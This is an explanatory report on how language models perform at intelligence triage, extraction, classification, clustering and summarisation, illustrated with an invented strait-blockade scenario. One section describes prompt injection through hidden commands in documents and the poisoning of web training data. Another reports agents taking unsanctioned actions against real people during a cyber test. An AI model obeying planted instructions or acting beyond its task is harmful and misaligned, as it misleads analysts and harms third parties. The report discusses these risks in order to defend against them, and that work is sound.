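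Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two OpenAI models that they had trained further on security material, including analysts' past triage decisions. Recall ranged from 0.91 to 1.00, but precision was only 0.27 to 0.40. The recall figures imply that 99 of the 488 articles were relevant, so accepting every article would have given a precision of 0.20. Working from short descriptions, GPT-4o found 98 of the 99 relevant articles but also accepted about 175 of the 389 irrelevant ones, a false-alarm rate of 45 per cent. In the strait example, that rate would send the analyst more than 22,000 irrelevant items a day. A broad stream would probably contain more items that are easy to reject, so the real rate might be lower, but it would have to be about twenty times lower to match the example.

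Giving the models the full article instead of a description reduced precision for all four, and the extra training did not improve precision. Between 55 and 60 per cent of the priority scores matched the analysts'. This is a weak result, because Microsoft's analysts have a table that sets the priority once someone has identified the type of threat and its target. An analyst could use these models to remove some of the irrelevant articles but could not trust them to rank the rest by priority. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

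Journalists also have too much incoming material to review. *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (Hagar, Silver and colleagues, 2025) tested five OpenAI models on finding uses of generative AI in newsrooms and rating how newsworthy each one was. In a test on 20 articles containing 75 such uses, the o3 model found 72 and raised seven false alarms. GPT-5, the newest of the five, found 60 and raised 24 false alarms with the same instructions. A team therefore cannot assume that a newer model will find as many relevant items as the one it replaces.

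The researchers then ran o3 on live material for a week. It processed 89 articles and extracted 274 items, and a reporter on the team rated a random sample of 20. For items rated at least 4 out of 5, precision and recall were both 0.50. The model overrated vague descriptions of new technology and underrated real-world impact, but three of its highly rated items were both valuable and new to the reporter. A sample of 20 is too small for a reliable estimate, and the recall figure covers only extracted items, so it leaves out anything the news alerts or the model missed.

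The human ratings in this study were also inconsistent. Three of the researchers rated the same 75 items, and their agreement ranged from 0.03 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When people disagree this much about what is newsworthy, a model cannot agree with all of them, and its measured recall depends heavily on whose ratings the team uses.

Security operations centres, which watch an organisation's computers for attacks, have begun to test agents that investigate before deciding. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded computer activity that included a real sequence of attack steps. Agents received 1,247 alerts, 225 of them linked to the attack, and could search the logs before closing an alert or passing it to a person. The researchers knew which alerts were linked to the attack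 but did not tell the agents, just as a team would do with planted items.

Five common agent designs missed between 40 and 70 per cent of the attack alerts, partly because the agents treated an empty search as grounds for dismissal. When their searches returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88 per cent of the attack alerts. An intelligence agent could make the same mistake if it searched for reports of sea mines, found none and rated a tip about minelaying lower as a result. Asking the agent to review its own decision made the results worse. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 correct ones into errors.

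Tsegai and colleagues then built a system with three agents. One gathers evidence and makes a decision, another challenges it, and a third settles the dispute, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. The system missed 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts and sent 18.4 per cent of all alerts to analysts, up from between 8.5 and 14 per cent. The improvement is large, but the researchers designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules, so it may do less well on attacks that look different. Making reports harder to dismiss than to escalate is still sensible for intelligence triage, because a discarded report may never be read again.

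### Why weak signals are harder to find

In all of these tests, somebody could say beforehand what a relevant item looked like. A relevance score essentially measures how closely an item resembles either the words of the requirement or examples that people once marked as relevant. This works for minelayers because everyone knows they matter, but it works less well for a weak signal, which may concern something that nobody has put in the requirement. If the neighbouring state planned to close the strait by frightening insurers, the first sign might be a dull notice about reinsurance terms, and a model screening for naval activity would be unlikely to flag it. Tsegai and colleagues note a related problem in security software, where older methods based on past activity can perform worse when an attack is new.

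There is also no agreed right answer about what a weak signal means when it appears. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025) describes these signals as weak because their meaning depends on human interpretation. An odd observation may be noise, or it may be a real event that soon passes and changes nothing. When the researchers asked Microsoft's Copilot whether reports of eye infections in cattle were a weak signal for human health, its reply treated them as plainly a signal and never directly answered the question. It is also uncertain where to look. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that early signs often appear in the huge amount of "grey literature", which is material outside formal publishing.

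In *BackTrend*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested models on weak signals by working backwards. They took 25 AI research topics that had become prominent by 2024 and used publication records to find obscure lines of work that later grew. Two experts checked the candidates and kept 66. Each system then received the name of a topic and had to list its early precursors using only evidence from before 2024.

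The best system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 10.1 per cent. Even when the researchers ignored false alarms and looked only at each system's ten most confident answers, the best system found 18.5 per cent of the signals. Many wrong answers were close, such as a neighbouring research problem or one that was too broad. More searching helped one research agent up to a point. Its top ten answers covered 6.6 per cent of the signals with no searches, 18.2 per cent with eight rounds and 10.4 per cent with no limit on searches.

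These scores probably understate how many useful signals the systems found. Two people examined 100 predictions that matched nothing on the list, and one judged 57 of them plausible weak signals while the other judged 49 plausible. But the test was also easier than real foresight work. Some models had trained on text from after 2023, so their predictions may have drawn on how a topic actually developed. The systems also started from a topic known to have succeeded, whereas a foresight team has to notice a signal before it knows which topic the signal points to.

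A team could ask the model to flag whatever is unusual instead of whatever is relevant. Robert Dover of the University of Hull, writing for the Finnish think tank Centrum Balticum, says language models are good at spotting outliers and could greatly improve horizon scanning by showing where terminology shifts over time or between places. This is worth trying, but most unusual items mean nothing, so the base-rate problem is worse than when the model flags relevant items. The team also cannot easily measure recall by planting weak signals, because it can plant only signals it already recognises.

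### How an opponent can manipulate monitoring

Intelligence teams also have to assume that some of what they monitor was written to mislead them. If an opponent floods the stream and 2,000 invented stories about minelaying reach the top of the queue in the example, the queue almost triples in length and only 1.6 per cent of it is the 48 real items. The analyst will skim, or the team will raise the threshold and lose genuine reports. A test with planted items would not reveal the flood, because it measures recall, which does not count false alarms. The team would have to watch for sudden changes in the length and content of the queue, and remember that all 2,000 stories may share one origin.

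An opponent can also publish false claims on the web, where developers collect training text and search tools retrieve pages. If a claim appears on enough pages, a model can come to treat it as true. For example, if many pages described a harbour's unusual activity as a routine yearly exercise, the model might give a true report of that activity a low score. This method is slower and less certain than flooding, but harder to detect, because the false text need never pass through the agency's own stream.

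Hidden instructions are more direct. A model receives both its instructions and the document as text, and it can confuse the two. Someone can therefore add a command to a document, perhaps where a human reader would not see it, telling the model to treat the document as unimportant. Software can strip out hidden text, and the team can instruct the model to ignore commands in documents, but neither step is guaranteed to work.

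There is little public research on how well monitoring systems withstand manipulation. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies and found that researchers had tested agents only under benign conditions, even though other studies had documented the poisoning of threat databases and the spread of misinformation in open-source communities. They still recommend that models support collection and triage while analysts keep verification. That may be reasonable, but their finding means that the recall figures behind it come from material nobody had tampered with. Dover considers even the most sophisticated systems highly vulnerable to manipulation and wants agencies to test assessments against deliberate poisoning and compare them with other kinds of source.

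### Models that read and agents that act

The damage a manipulated model can do depends on which actions it can take. A model that only reads text and returns a number can give a bad score, which the team can correct if it kept the item. An agent that collects online can open pages, fill in forms, create accounts or send messages, so a hidden instruction could lead it to reveal what the service is looking for. Even during ordinary searches, website owners can see which pages the agent requests. Palmieri and colleagues raise a related concern about commercial cloud models, whose operators handle every query that passes through them.

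An agent can also exceed its task when no opponent has manipulated it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations on the live internet during a cyber test. The actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, with internet access deliberately on and the developers' misuse filters off. Intelligence collection is a different task from a hacking exercise, and the institute could not say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. But an intelligence service has little reason to accept the risk for triage, because separate software can fetch documents from a fixed list of sources, and the model that scores them needs no internet access.

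### When a team can delegate triage

A team can reasonably let a model discard items on a known topic if its analysts agree on what is relevant. To check this, two analysts can separately sort the same few hundred items, using only the written requirement. If they often disagree, the team should rewrite the requirement before testing any model against it. The team then needs to set the threshold based on how many misses it can accept, rather than how many items its analysts can read in a day. If the queue is too long, the team needs a more precise model, a narrower requirement or another reader.

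The team should plant test items continuously and repeat the full test whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the sources. Some of the planted items should imitate deception, including documents with harmless hidden instructions. The software should keep everything it filters out in searchable form, so that when the minister's question shifts from a blockade to insurance, the team can score last month's material again under the new requirement.

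Some material should bypass the score and go straight to an analyst. A case officer's report from inside the naval ministry is rare enough for an analyst to read in full, and a wrong score could do more harm than the saved reading time is worth. Warnings that need action within hours should also bypass the score, because recovering one from the archive next week would be too late.

For weak signals, the model should only add to what people find. A foresight team can give it a large set of obscure sources and read its suggestions alongside signals that human scanners have picked by hand. The team in Singapore still prefers to pick signals by hand. Foresight teams should also spend some time each week reading material that no model has filtered, with no requirement in mind.

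## How well do models extract, classify and cluster?

After triage, a team must turn the remaining reports into data it can search, count and compare. Extraction pulls names, dates, places and events out of text. Classification puts items into categories that people have defined. Clustering groups similar items without predefined categories, and the model often names the groups. Researchers usually test models on these tasks against human coders, who label text according to written rules. *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research*, a review of such work, found agreement rates between models and human coders ranging from 36 to 99 per cent. It attributes the spread to differences in the task, instructions, data and model.

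### Extracting facts from text

Suppose a newspaper reports that three minelayers will leave the northern base next Tuesday for an exercise. A useful record contains the type and number of ships, the base and a calendar date, which the model has to work out from the publication date. The record also has to show that the navy has announced the departure but nobody has yet observed it. If the model records the departure as having happened, the team's timeline will contain an event that may never take place.

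Models already do well on some extraction tasks. In *LLMs outperforming humans in complex text analysis is good news for researchers*, Bermejo describes a test that he and three co-authors published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. Four models had to list and count the municipalities in each of 210 Spanish news articles about a controversial €30 billion programme to support local governments. They also had three classification tasks. They had to decide whether the article criticised the municipal government and, if there was any criticism, choose from lists who made it and who it was aimed at. The researchers prepared a benchmark of correct answers and gave the same tasks to 146 human coders, each of whom read three articles.

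All four models did better than the human coders on all five tasks. Some questions needed background knowledge, such as whether "Barcelona" meant the city or the province. Both groups scored lower on longer and harder articles, but the models did better on these than people did on short, simple articles. The models finished in minutes and cost less than $15 on top of subscriptions, while the median person took about 17 minutes on three articles.

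The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024 or earlier, so current models may well do even better. But the human coders were a weaker benchmark than they might seem. Each coded only three articles, which left little chance to get good at the task. An analyst who has followed the strait for ten years would be harder to beat.

Bermejo and his co-authors also measured how often a coder got everything right for an article. This figure matters most to a team that files whole records, because it can be much lower than the score on any one field. If a model fills in five fields and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, only 77 per cent of the records will contain no errors.

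A model can also score highly because the fields it extracts are easy. One trial of a tool built on OpenAI's o3 model reported perfect extraction from papers on infectious disease. Challener and O'Horo (2026), in *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"*, object that the tool filled in fields such as theme, time, place and person, which a reader could find in a paper's abstract. It extracted no effect estimates or denominators. An intelligence team could make the same mistake by testing a model on extracting ship names and then trusting it to report how many of the fleet's minelayers had left port.

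Models can also attribute statements to the wrong speaker. In *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*, models that coded a focus group had a strict hallucination rate of only 1.2 per cent. But with an open-ended prompt they became worse at telling speakers apart, even though the transcript clearly labelled the researcher's words. This error could be serious in a debriefing. If a case officer asks whether the ships were loading mines and the source says he could not see, a model that confuses the two may record that the source reported mines.

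Some tasks require models to mark the exact words that show something, such as a propaganda technique. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) found only moderate agreement between models and skilled human annotators on such tasks, although the models made errors at about the same rate as skilled crowdworkers. *Analyzing Nurse Sentiment in a Dutch Regional Newspaper During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that other researchers have caught models inventing quotations that did not appear in the transcript. Software can detect these by searching the source, but it cannot tell whether a genuine quotation supports its label.

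### Classifying items by someone else's rules

Classification depends on a codebook, a document that defines each category and explains how to handle difficult cases. Political scientists have used codebooks for decades to turn news into records of who did what to whom. In one such scheme, PLOVER, an activist's announcement of a hunger strike against the security forces counts as a threat, the strike itself as a protest, and ending it after negotiations as a concession. A coder therefore can't choose the right category from the words "hunger strike" alone.

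He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, tested four small open models on 1,033 examples of this kind, with 15 categories. They scored the models by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. With only the category names, the average score was 0.457. Short definitions raised it to 0.574, and worked examples with rules for confusing cases raised it to 0.633. When the models only had to separate cooperation from conflict, the full codebook raised the score only slightly, from 0.893 to 0.914.

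He and colleagues then reversed the order of the codebook's entries, without changing any name or definition, and 21.2 per cent of the labels in a subset of 312 examples changed. A person who had read the codebook properly would have no reason to change any of them. The models had between seven and nine billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, which may be more consistent. An older system, built specifically for this scheme, scored 0.824, well above all four models. A team that uses the same categories for years may therefore do better with a specialised tool than with a general model and a long prompt.

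The results also depend on how much interpretation a category requires. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026), the best models agreed with an expert benchmark on 87 to 93 per cent of codes for humanitarian transcripts. The study suggests that this may be more consistent than routine coding in many aid organisations, where staff rarely have the two experts' time and training. News frames, the angles from which articles present an issue, were harder to code. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) found models satisfactory at simple tasks such as judging relevance but inadequate for complex frames, and worse than manual coders on every task. Breaking the judgement into simpler indicator questions hardly improved the results, so splitting a task may make the answers easier to check but not much better.

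Agreement rates can also mislead when a category is rare. Suppose two coders each mark 20 of 1,000 passages as threats, with only 10 passages in common. They agree on 98 per cent of the passages, mostly because there are 970 that neither marked. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is only 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. If a vendor offers a raw agreement rate for a rare event, the team should ask how often the event occurred.

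### Errors that lean in one direction

A model that makes errors equally in both directions may still produce a roughly correct total. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) tested whether models make more errors in one direction than the other. They had models label descriptions of 1,000 events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon, then compared the labels with those of ACLED, a project that records political violence around the world. Four small open models chose the right category out of six 62 to 79 per cent of the time. One of them, Google's Gemma, labelled 18.29 per cent of battles as violence against civilians and never made the opposite error. A human rights organisation that used this model to count attacks on civilians would get too high a total, and checking more of its labels for accuracy alone would not reveal why.

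The wording of a report could also change the label. Phrases that made an actor seem illegitimate changed up to 66.7 per cent of the labels in Cameroon and 34.2 per cent in Nigeria. Many of the reports an intelligence service reads come from people with a stake in how events are described. The neighbouring state's press office could describe every coastguard patrol near the strait as a response to piracy, and a model might classify the patrols that way.

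Muki and Owolabi also trained two models on 81,104 African events from ACLED. They reached 94 to 97 per cent accuracy, and changes in wording rarely affected them. Both had learned from the same project's records, though, so part of their advantage may come from familiarity with how ACLED writes and labels events.

The study reports that these two models still had an actor bias, because they labelled acts by state forces as violence against civilians less often than acts by other armed groups. That gap alone is weak evidence of bias. For the adapted model AfroConfliBERT, it was about 31 percentage points in Nigeria, but the model was 97 per cent accurate there and its error rates for the two groups did not differ significantly. Most of the gap must therefore already be in ACLED's labels. It may reflect what the groups did or how people reported it, and no test against ACLED can distinguish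 between these explanations.

All six models did worse on Cameroon than on Nigeria, but this difference between countries does not show how models handle languages with little training text. The evidence on languages is older and more encouraging. In *Large language models outperform expert coders and supervised classifiers*, Törnberg (2024) found that GPT-4 identified politicians' affiliations from single messages on X in 11 countries better than human coders did in every language tested. But party politics gets much more coverage online than a port bulletin in a language with few speakers, so a team should measure accuracy on its own material in each language it monitors.

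Such a test works only if the answers were not in the model's training data. Public event databases, including their labels, may well be. *Coding with the machines* avoids this problem by testing models on newly coded events that extend a dataset beyond its public version. An intelligence service can similarly test models on its own files, which no developer has trained on.

### How a small error becomes a false trend

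Analysts often count labelled events and look for changes over time. In an invented example, a team collects 10,000 reports about the strait each month and wants to know how many describe harassment of merchant ships. The true number is 300 in both January and June, and the model correctly labels 90 per cent of these each time. In January it also mislabels 2 per cent of the other reports as harassment. By June, state media have begun to call routine inspections "confrontations", and the model mislabels 3 per cent of the other reports.

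| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of real harassment | 300 | 300 |
| Real harassment the model labels correctly | 270 | 270 |
| Other reports mislabelled as harassment | 194 | 291 |
| **Model's count** | **464** | **561** |

The chart shows a 21 per cent increase in harassment, although only the vocabulary has changed. The model's overall accuracy has fallen only from 97.8 to 96.8 per cent, which few managers would notice. Even a constant error rate distorts trends. If real harassment doubled to 600 reports and the model still mislabelled 2 per cent of the other reports as harassment, its count would rise by only 57 per cent, from 464 to 728.

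The team can correct the count with a hand-labelled sample. In June it draws 200 of the 561 flagged reports at random, and 1,000 of the 9,439 unflagged ones. Analysts label them without seeing what the model chose. Suppose they find real harassment in 96 of the 200, or 48 per cent, and in 3 of the 1,000, or 0.3 per cent. The corrected count is

(561 × 0.48) + (9,439 × 0.003) ≈ 298

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 260 to 360, which excludes the model's count of 561. The model's labels are still useful because they narrow the interval. If the analysts had labelled 1,200 reports at random, it would run from about 220 to 410, because most of their effort would have gone on irrelevant reports.

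This method corrects the total but not the individual records, so an analyst who opens a wrongly flagged report still sees the wrong label. The sample also has to be random, because analysts who check only the reports that look odd to them cannot scale the result up to the whole month. June's error rates are not a reliable guide to July's if the model, the instructions or the sources have changed.

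Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often models' labelling errors lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The strongest models led to wrong conclusions for about 31 per cent of the hypotheses and the smallest for about half. Most of the wrong conclusions missed a real difference. The risk ranged from 5 per cent for detecting humour to over 65 per cent for classifying ideology and frames with some models. The models are now more than a year old, but among those tested, better performance reduced the risk without removing it.

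The wording of the prompt explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion, so careful prompting is a poor substitute for checking. Baumann and colleagues also found no link between how well human coders agreed and how often the models led to wrong conclusions. If analysts agree on what counts as harassment, their definition is clear, but they still have to test whether the model applies it.

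An unscrupulous researcher could choose a model and prompt to get the result they want. Baumann and colleagues could produce a statistically significant effect in 94.4 per cent of cases where no real effect existed by picking a model and one of a few paraphrased prompts. An intelligence team could do this unintentionally if a manager expects an increase in harassment, the first chart shows none, and someone adjusts the prompt until the increase appears. The team can prevent this by fixing the model and prompt before it looks at the trend, and by recording any configuration it tries afterwards.

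The statistical corrections that Baumann and colleagues tested brought false positives down to the intended rate, but they increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. In the strait example, the corrected interval is so wide that analysts could miss a real increase from 300 to 330. Using 100 human labels and no model labels produced false positives about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 30 to 40 per cent when the researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. A team that only wants to know whether a common type of event has become more frequent may do better to use only a hand-labelled sample.

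### Clusters depend on their settings

Clustering software usually turns each item into a list of numbers, as retrieval software does, and groups the items whose lists lie close together. Somebody has to choose how close is close enough, or how many groups there should be. For a simple illustration, imagine that a transport ministry's software places five signals on a single line:

- 1: Insurers raise premiums for ships using the strait.
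- 2: Insurers refuse to cover crewless ships.
- 4: A shipping line tests a crewless ship.
- 7: A port orders automated cranes.
- 8: Dockworkers strike over automated cranes.

The software joins neighbouring signals when the gap between them is no larger than a set limit.

| Largest gap allowed | Resulting groups |
|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2}, {4}, {7, 8} |
| 2 | {1, 2, 4}, {7, 8} |
| 3 | {1, 2, 4, 7, 8} |

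None of these results is wrong. Real systems compare items on hundreds of dimensions, which leaves more room for such differences. Changing the software that produces the numbers can also change every item's position. *LLMs in Content Coding*, a set of notes on a conference session, reports that choosing a clustering method was one of the main difficulties in a project Fabio Giglietto presented in 2024. His team clustered about 85,000 news articles shared on Facebook around two Italian elections and used GPT-4-turbo to identify each cluster's dominant topic.

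Naming a group also takes interpretation, because whoever names it decides what its members have in common and which differences to ignore. With a limit of 2, the first group contains the premiums, the refusal of cover and the crewless ship. Two of the three mention crewless ships, so a model might name the group "Crewless shipping". An analyst who studies danger on trade routes would probably skip a group with that name and miss that premiums in the strait had gone up. "Insurers react to new risks" would fit about as well and lead to different questions.

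Models can name themes in ways that people accept. In *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Tools With Human Coding*, a study of Australian public health material from the COVID-19 pandemic, 13 of a model's 20 themes fully matched those of human coders and the other seven partly matched. The researchers rated all 20 "very reasonable". This is a good result for a quick overview of a large dataset. But other themes might also have been reasonable, and a plausible name may discourage an analyst from looking for them. The humanitarian study also notes that models apply existing codes more easily than they come up with themes.

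In foresight work, the least obvious groupings may be the most valuable. The team in Singapore grouped delivery robots with personal trainers, which software that groups text by similar meaning would probably not do.

### Automated foresight pipelines

Some technology-foresight teams now chain these tasks together. In a typical pipeline, a model first proposes search terms. Software then collects patents, scientific papers and news, removes duplicates, and extracts facts about each technology, such as who is developing it and how mature it is. The system groups the technologies and drafts a profile of each, which experts review. Before language models, text-mining tools could find word patterns in patents, but people had to do most of the interpretation.

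*Outsmarting uncertainty*, a Queensland University of Technology article promoting its own researchers' work, reports that staff hours fell by 60 to 70 per cent in a government pilot and the cost of producing scenarios fell by about 60 per cent. It also reports that automatically removing near-duplicates cut manual extraction by 95.2 per cent, and that the team produced eight scenarios instead of the usual four. These are the builders' own figures for effort and output. They do not show whether the extracted facts were right or whether eight scenarios served the government better than four.

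The largest saving also came from removing duplicates, a step that deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Two policy documents may differ only in one sentence, where the newer one drops a commitment to keep a shipping lane open. Software that treats them as duplicates may keep only the older one, and no later step can recover the change. QUT recommends that experts validate the output and that teams trace each insight back to its source document. To catch this kind of error, experts would need access to the deleted duplicates as well as the final profiles.

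### Checks for each task

For extraction, the team should measure errors separately for each field and spend most of its checking on the fields that could change an assessment. Recording a planned departure as completed could alter a warning, for example, so departure status needs more checking than the spelling of a port. The test set should contain many relative dates, negations, repeated reports of the same event and conversations with several speakers. Software can confirm that every extracted name and quotation appears in the source, but a person must check the meaning of a sample of records and of every record that supports a key judgement.

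A classifier needs a test set that at least two analysts have labelled independently, with enough examples of each language, source and type of actor to reveal systematic errors. The team should run the set again with the codebook in reverse order and with loaded phrases added to some reports. If many labels change, it should simplify the categories or try another model. The team can also use the model as a second coder. *A systematic workflow for utilizing and evaluating large language models* recommends this for policy debates because the model performs worse than a human coder but can help find labels that need review. For any published count, analysts should label a fresh random sample in each period. When the team changes models, it should run both on the same few months of material to avoid mistaking an effect of the switch for a change in the world.

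Clusters have no correct answers to check against, so the team has to test whether they are stable. It can run the software with several settings and note which items stay together. In the shipping example, the two insurance signals and the two crane signals remain together at all three limits, but the crewless ship moves. Analysts should read the items in a cluster before they see the model's name for it, write their own name, and re-examine the cluster if the names differ. They should also read the items that fit no cluster. A team can let a model extract routine facts or apply a tested codebook while people check only a sample, but it should treat clusters and their names as suggestions.

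## Can a model summarise reporting and draft assessments?

After sorting its reports and extracting the facts, a team has three writing tasks that look alike because each turns a lot of text into a few paragraphs. The first is to condense one document into a summary that a reader can check against the original. The second is to synthesise many documents, which also requires deciding which reports agree, which repeat one another and what to do when they conflict. The third is to draft a key judgement, which states something that none of the documents contains, such as that a neighbouring state is unlikely to close a strait in the next six months.

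### A fluent summary with four faults

Even the simplest of these jobs can go wrong. Suppose a service receives this invented report:

> A port official said on 6 May that Captain Daran may have ordered the minelayers to take on stores for an exercise. The official has not been inside the northern base since March. A dockyard clerk who works there saw no stores loaded. Commander Daran, the captain's brother, left the base on 5 May.

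A model condenses it to two sentences:

> Port sources report that Captain Daran has ordered the minelayers to take on stores. He left the northern base on 5 May.

The summary reads well, but it changes "may have ordered" to "has ordered" and treats the captain and his brother as one man. The phrase "port sources" implies that the official and the clerk agree, when the clerk's account casts doubt on the official's. The summary omits the exercise and the official's lack of recent access to the base, which are the best reasons for the minister not to worry. Software that checks for invented names and dates would miss these errors, because every name and date in the summary comes from the report.

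An analyst can catch the lost hedge and the brothers merged into one person by checking each sentence of the summary against the report, but has to read the whole report to catch the omissions.

### What happens to "may" and "possibly"

Models often drop hedges. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) tested how well models preserve the level of certainty when they rephrase text, and found that most tended to increase it. In one case, a small model turned a radiologist's tentative impression into a definite statement that lung disease was the cause. When models rewrote text repeatedly, most of the change in scientific text came in the first rewrite, while changes in medical text accumulated from one rewrite to the next.

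In intelligence work, a source's remark may pass through a report, a summary, a weekly digest and a draft assessment, and could lose its hedge at any of those steps. A team can reduce this risk by having the model work from the original report at every stage instead of from the previous summary.

Informal hedges seem the most likely to be lost in a summary. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, found that compressing transcripts mainly removed conversational expressions of doubt and kept more of the formal ones. People questioned by a case officer usually express doubt informally. A source who says "I think he was sort of in charge" may appear in the summary as having identified the commander.

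Formal terms for likelihood are also risky to paraphrase in US assessments, because each stands for a range of probabilities. A model that shortens "very unlikely" to "unlikely" moves the judgement into a higher range, but an editor might think only the style has changed.

A service can measure the problem on its own reports. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark for clinical text, counts how often a model keeps the original level of uncertainty, reduces it, removes it entirely, or adds doubt that was not there. Added doubt is also useful to track because a model that hedges everything could obscure a clear warning.

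### Summaries that claim too much

A summary can also broaden a finding even when it keeps every hedge. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They checked whether a summary turned a finding about a specific group into a claim about a whole category, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation.

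For example, one abstract reported that two weekly doses of a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. An intelligence summary could similarly turn "three of the five tankers we tracked turned back" into "tankers are avoiding the strait". *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) warns that different audiences can interpret such unquantified statements differently. A minister might take the statement about tankers to mean nearly all of them.

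Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained at least one of these broader claims. The summaries contained them much more often:

| Model | Summaries with broader claims, plain request | Summaries with broader claims, when told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Telling a model to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse for three of these four models, and across the study it nearly doubled the odds of a broader claim. The odds were 76 per cent lower when the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was set to zero rather than 0.7. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of the full articles with ones that experts had written for a medical digest, and the odds of a broader claim were almost five times as high for the models.

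The study measured wording and did not assess whether the broader claims were false. Its human writers were specialists addressing other specialists, so a press officer might have done no better than the models. Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between Claude's summaries and the originals, but the difference only narrowly missed statistical significance for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which made broader claims in 40 of 100 summaries, twice as many as the abstracts did. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* quotes Patricia Thaine of the company Private AI, who wanted the test extended to texts in other languages, which intelligence services would also need.

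All ten models are now more than eighteen months old. The newer ones tended to overgeneralise more, although ChatGPT-4.5 did better than ChatGPT-4o. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested a related task, extracting and appraising evidence from single cancer papers, and found that reasoning models, particularly the GPT-5 family, were indistinguishable from experts. The models followed tightly constrained instructions, which probably helped. A team could do the same by asking for a summary with fixed fields, such as who made the claim, how they knew, how certain they were and what would limit the finding. The study also found that the models still needed to improve at identifying contradictions, a weakness that matters more when a model has to combine many documents.

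### When sources disagree

*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) reports that many summarising systems play down disagreement and give too much space to the majority view. Suppose nine press articles describe the activity in the harbours as a yearly exercise, while one well-placed source says the crews have never practised this. A summary that weights each account by the number of sources behind it will favour the exercise explanation, even if all nine articles repeat the same navy press release.

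Aghaebe and colleagues separated deciding what the sources jointly support from writing it up. Their system converts each document into a structured set of beliefs and combines the sets using explicit rules for handling conflicts. The language model then only puts the result into words. Sufficiently large models could do as well when they handled both steps themselves, but not reliably across different models, whereas the two-step method performed consistently. It also lets an intelligence analyst inspect the combined beliefs before the model writes anything.

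Instructions can also help models summarise conflicting accounts. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), a study of conflicting historical narratives, found that ordinary summarising prompts encouraged models to invent a consensus, but that prompts requiring them to preserve the conflict produced more neutral summaries.

But preserving every conflict would be a mistake. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) sorts conflicts into six types. Some have a correct answer, for example when one claim is disinformation or out of date. In others the summary should keep the differences, because the sources hold different views, give different levels of detail or refer to different things by the same name. The port official and the clerk could disagree because one of them is lying, or because they are describing different days. If the model writes only that the sources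 differ, the analyst still has to work out why.

### A pipeline for humanitarian situation reports

Humanitarian agencies do similar work when they write situation reports, which tell relief organisations what has happened in a crisis and what people need. In *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting*, Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri (2025) built a system that writes these reports without human intervention, and tested it on 1,117 documents about 13 events, including floods in Afghanistan and the conflict in Sudan.

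The system splits the documents into passages of four sentences and groups passages on similar subjects. GPT-4o writes questions about each group, and Gemini 2.5 Flash removes unsuitable ones. The system then retrieves relevant passages, and Gemini uses them to write answers with citations. GPT-4o condenses the answers into summaries by topic, and the system adds an executive summary.

Three humanitarian experts judged 150 of the questions and on average rated 84.7 per cent relevant, 84.0 per cent important and 76.4 per cent urgent. Annotators familiar with the field then checked 130 answers containing 983 claims and rated 86.3 per cent of the answers relevant. The cited passages fully supported 76.4 per cent of the claims and partly supported another 5.9 per cent, which leaves almost 18 per cent without support. Elsewhere the paper puts the unsupported share at 13.4 per cent. At these rates,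 a report with 30 claims would contain about four or five that its citations did not support.

Five experts also compared the finished reports with those of two other automated systems. Three of the four who gave an overall ranking preferred the new system, though none of the three systems scored particularly well for reliability. Four of the five experts came from UNICEF, where one of the paper's authors also works. The study did not compare the reports with ones written by people, so it cannot show whether the system could replace a human author. It does show that the system can produce a well-organised draft for under $2, but someone still has to check every claim.

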